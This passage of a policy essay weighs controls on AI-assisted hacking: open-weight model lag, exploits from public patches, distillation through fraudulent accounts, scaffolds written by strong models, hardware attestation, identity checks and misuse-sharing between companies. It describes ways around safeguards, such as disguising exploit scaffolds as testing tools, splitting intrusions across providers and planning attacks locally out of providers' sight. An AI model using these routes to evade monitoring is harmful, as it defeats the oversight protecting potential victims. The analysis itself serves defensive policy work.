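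In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) then used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Even an organisation that installs every update on the day it arrives may be too late to prevent this kind of attack.

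### How far the downloadable models lag

A control on a hosted model loses much of its value once people can download an equally capable model. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka used an index of general ability and estimated a lag of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

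Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general capability, which probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The measured lag also depends on the dates used. Lee and Barry made their comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. Lee and Barry measured GLM-5.3 about two months after its announcement, so some of their six to seven months had already passed by then simply because they measured later. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's,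 and found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity for somewhat older models.

The choice of tests can have a larger effect than any of this. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public tests. But private testers often rely on outside companies to host the open-weight models, and the post notes that faulty hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

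Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Lee and Barry's comparison includes Mythos Preview, but leaving it out would change little, because GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and also scored higher than GLM-5.3.

A model can be only months behind the best models and still be significantly less capable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 160 points on the cybersecurity index and the best closed models 171. That 11-point gap is larger than the 8-point step from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview in spring, which led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

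Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the lag matters as much as many people fear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he defends his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and more than a month after its release he had found little public evidence of new harm. He points out that even the Firefox exploit is only one of several steps in an attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a prepared website.

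A month is a short time for stolen data or a hidden intrusion to be discovered, so this evidence is weak. Lambert admits he is nervous about the claim after a wave of serious software flaws became public in October. His narrower point, that open weights speed up existing kinds of attack more than they create new ones, fits the evidence better. Faster attacks are still a danger to a hospital that needs months to install a patch.

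### Training on a protected model's answers

Other developers can use a closed model's answers to catch up. In a process called distillation, they send it many questions and train a weaker model to produce similar answers. They can also train the weaker model on the stronger one's explanations, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have stopped little of it unless the limit also restricted normal customers.

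The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other models learned from them. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, credits the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the usual work on data, algorithms, architecture and tools. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. Copying could plausibly have shortened the lag, but these accounts don't allow an estimate in months.

Filters only partly protect a dangerous skill from being copied. If a classifier blocks working exploits, the answers collected to train a new model will contain few of them. Those answers will still contain plenty of good programming and debugging, which an attacker also needs and which a filter can't block without making the product useless. The original model's safeguards aren't copied with its answers, so the new model's developer has to add its own.

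Providers can make a model harder to copy by hiding its reasoning and showing only a summary. This also leaves honest customers with less information for checking an answer, and copiers can still train their own models on the answers.

### A strong model that writes the scaffold

A strong model can also improve a weak one without any training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The tasks came from four tests of social reasoning. A typical question is where a person will look for an object that somebody moved while they were out of the room.

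The strong model received 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, tried it on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 without a scaffold and averaged 0.76 over 57 runs with a scaffold. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 0.91.

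Much of this improvement came from ordinary code in the scaffolds, not from the small model. The code recognised the type of question and often worked out the answer by fixed rules, so what the strong model passed on was largely a program for solving these particular tests. In the best run, code or rules settled 86% of the questions. In another run, which scored 0.88, they settled practically all of them, leaving the small model almost nothing to do.

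The method also worked with a weaker builder. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote scaffolds for itself, its score rose by 0.19 on average, half the average gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds.

The eight best scaffolds still averaged only 0.70 on questions with four levels of nested belief (what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on) and 0.68 on one type of question about a person's goal. Scaffolds worsened the results of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small model that already did well on most of the tests, in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test.

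The result probably wouldn't carry over to a dangerous task. The questions in each test follow a few patterns, so rules based on 195 examples work for thousands more. Flaws in unfamiliar software vary much more, and laboratory work involves handling materials and equipment rather than choosing from a list of options. The builder also had the right answers to practise on, and an attacker who had a couple of hundred solved examples of a dangerous task might not need the scaffold.

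The exception is work that a computer can check. AgentFlow, for instance, improved its scaffolds without any solved examples. A strong model might refuse to write a scaffold for finding exploitable flaws, but a scaffold for testing software looks much the same.

A scaffold is much harder for the provider to notice than distillation. The best one in the experiment was about 1,300 lines of code, which is what a coding agent might write on an ordinary day. Once the user has it, it runs on their own computer with any small model, and the provider gets no further requests.

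### What a sealed server can prove

One proposed answer is hardware attestation, which Apple's Private Cloud Compute already uses. Before a phone sends a request, the server has to prove which software it is running. A chip in the server measures the software and signs the result with a key that the server's operator can't extract. The phone compares the result with the list of programs Apple has approved, and sends nothing if it doesn't match. Apple publishes the programs so outside researchers can inspect them.

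This protects the user against the people who run the servers. A model's developer could use the same technique to protect the model against its customers. It would deliver encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are running the developer's program, filters included. The hospital could then run a closed model in its own building and keep its patient records there, but it could not remove the filters.

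How well this would work depends on how hard it is to open the sealed part of the chip. Besides relying on the seal, Apple keeps a permanent public record of the hardware in use and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from at least two independent vendors. Apple's servers are also in data centres whose owners want the system to work, whereas a hostile customer would have the machine at home, with unlimited time to open it. One successful extraction would be enough to make the weights public permanently.

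Attestation proves what software a server is running but doesn't reveal the user's intent. A sealed server can refuse a request that looks dangerous by itself, but it can't link requests made a week apart unless it keeps a record, which Apple promises not to do. A provider could keep a short tally inside the sealed part, where its staff can't access it, and send out only a warning when the tally gets too high. That would be a reasonable compromise, though users would have to accept that the server stores something about them. These measures don't affect weights that are already public, because they run just as well on hardware without attestation.

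### What a compute provider can check

Most people don't own a server that can run the largest open-weight models, so they have to rent one. The provider could check who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Checks of this kind suit training better than inference, because training a large model takes many chips for a long time. A search as large as AgentFlow's might also attract attention. But AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rule strict enough to catch a $46 job would apply to nearly all of a cloud company's customers.

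A customer's name also reveals little about what they are doing. A compute provider could look inside the rented machines, but it could then read the hospital's patient records as well. Many customers pay for sealed servers to prevent that, and the seal hides an attacker's work equally well. Identity checks would still help the police after an attack and discourage some careless criminals. Attackers with their own hardware, a stolen account or a provider in another country would avoid the checks.

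### Warnings passed between companies

If an attacker gets one piece of a harmful task from Claude and another from GPT, each company has only part of the record. The companies could combine these parts by sharing signs of misuse.

AI companies can share descriptions of attack methods with little loss of privacy. If one company finds a scaffold that splits intrusions into harmless-looking jobs, it can tell the others what the requests look like without naming anyone. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing this information helps each company recognise a known method, but it doesn't reveal that accounts at different companies belong to the same person.

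For that, the companies would have to compare details such as phone numbers and payment cards. They could scramble the details first and compare only the scrambled versions, but this protects phone numbers poorly. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that scrambles a billion per second can try them all in ten seconds and find the match. Better cryptographic methods can reveal only the entries that two lists share. Even then, each company learns that a rival has flagged one of its customers.

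Shared lists would also spread each company's false alarms. If every company acted on the others' flags, the hospital's IT department could lose access to all the leading models at once because one company misread the department's password-reset emails. Customers would need a way to appeal.

The companies also can't share records of work that never reaches them. If a local model on the attacker's computer plans the attack and the cloud models only fill in pieces, even the companies' combined records would lack the plan.
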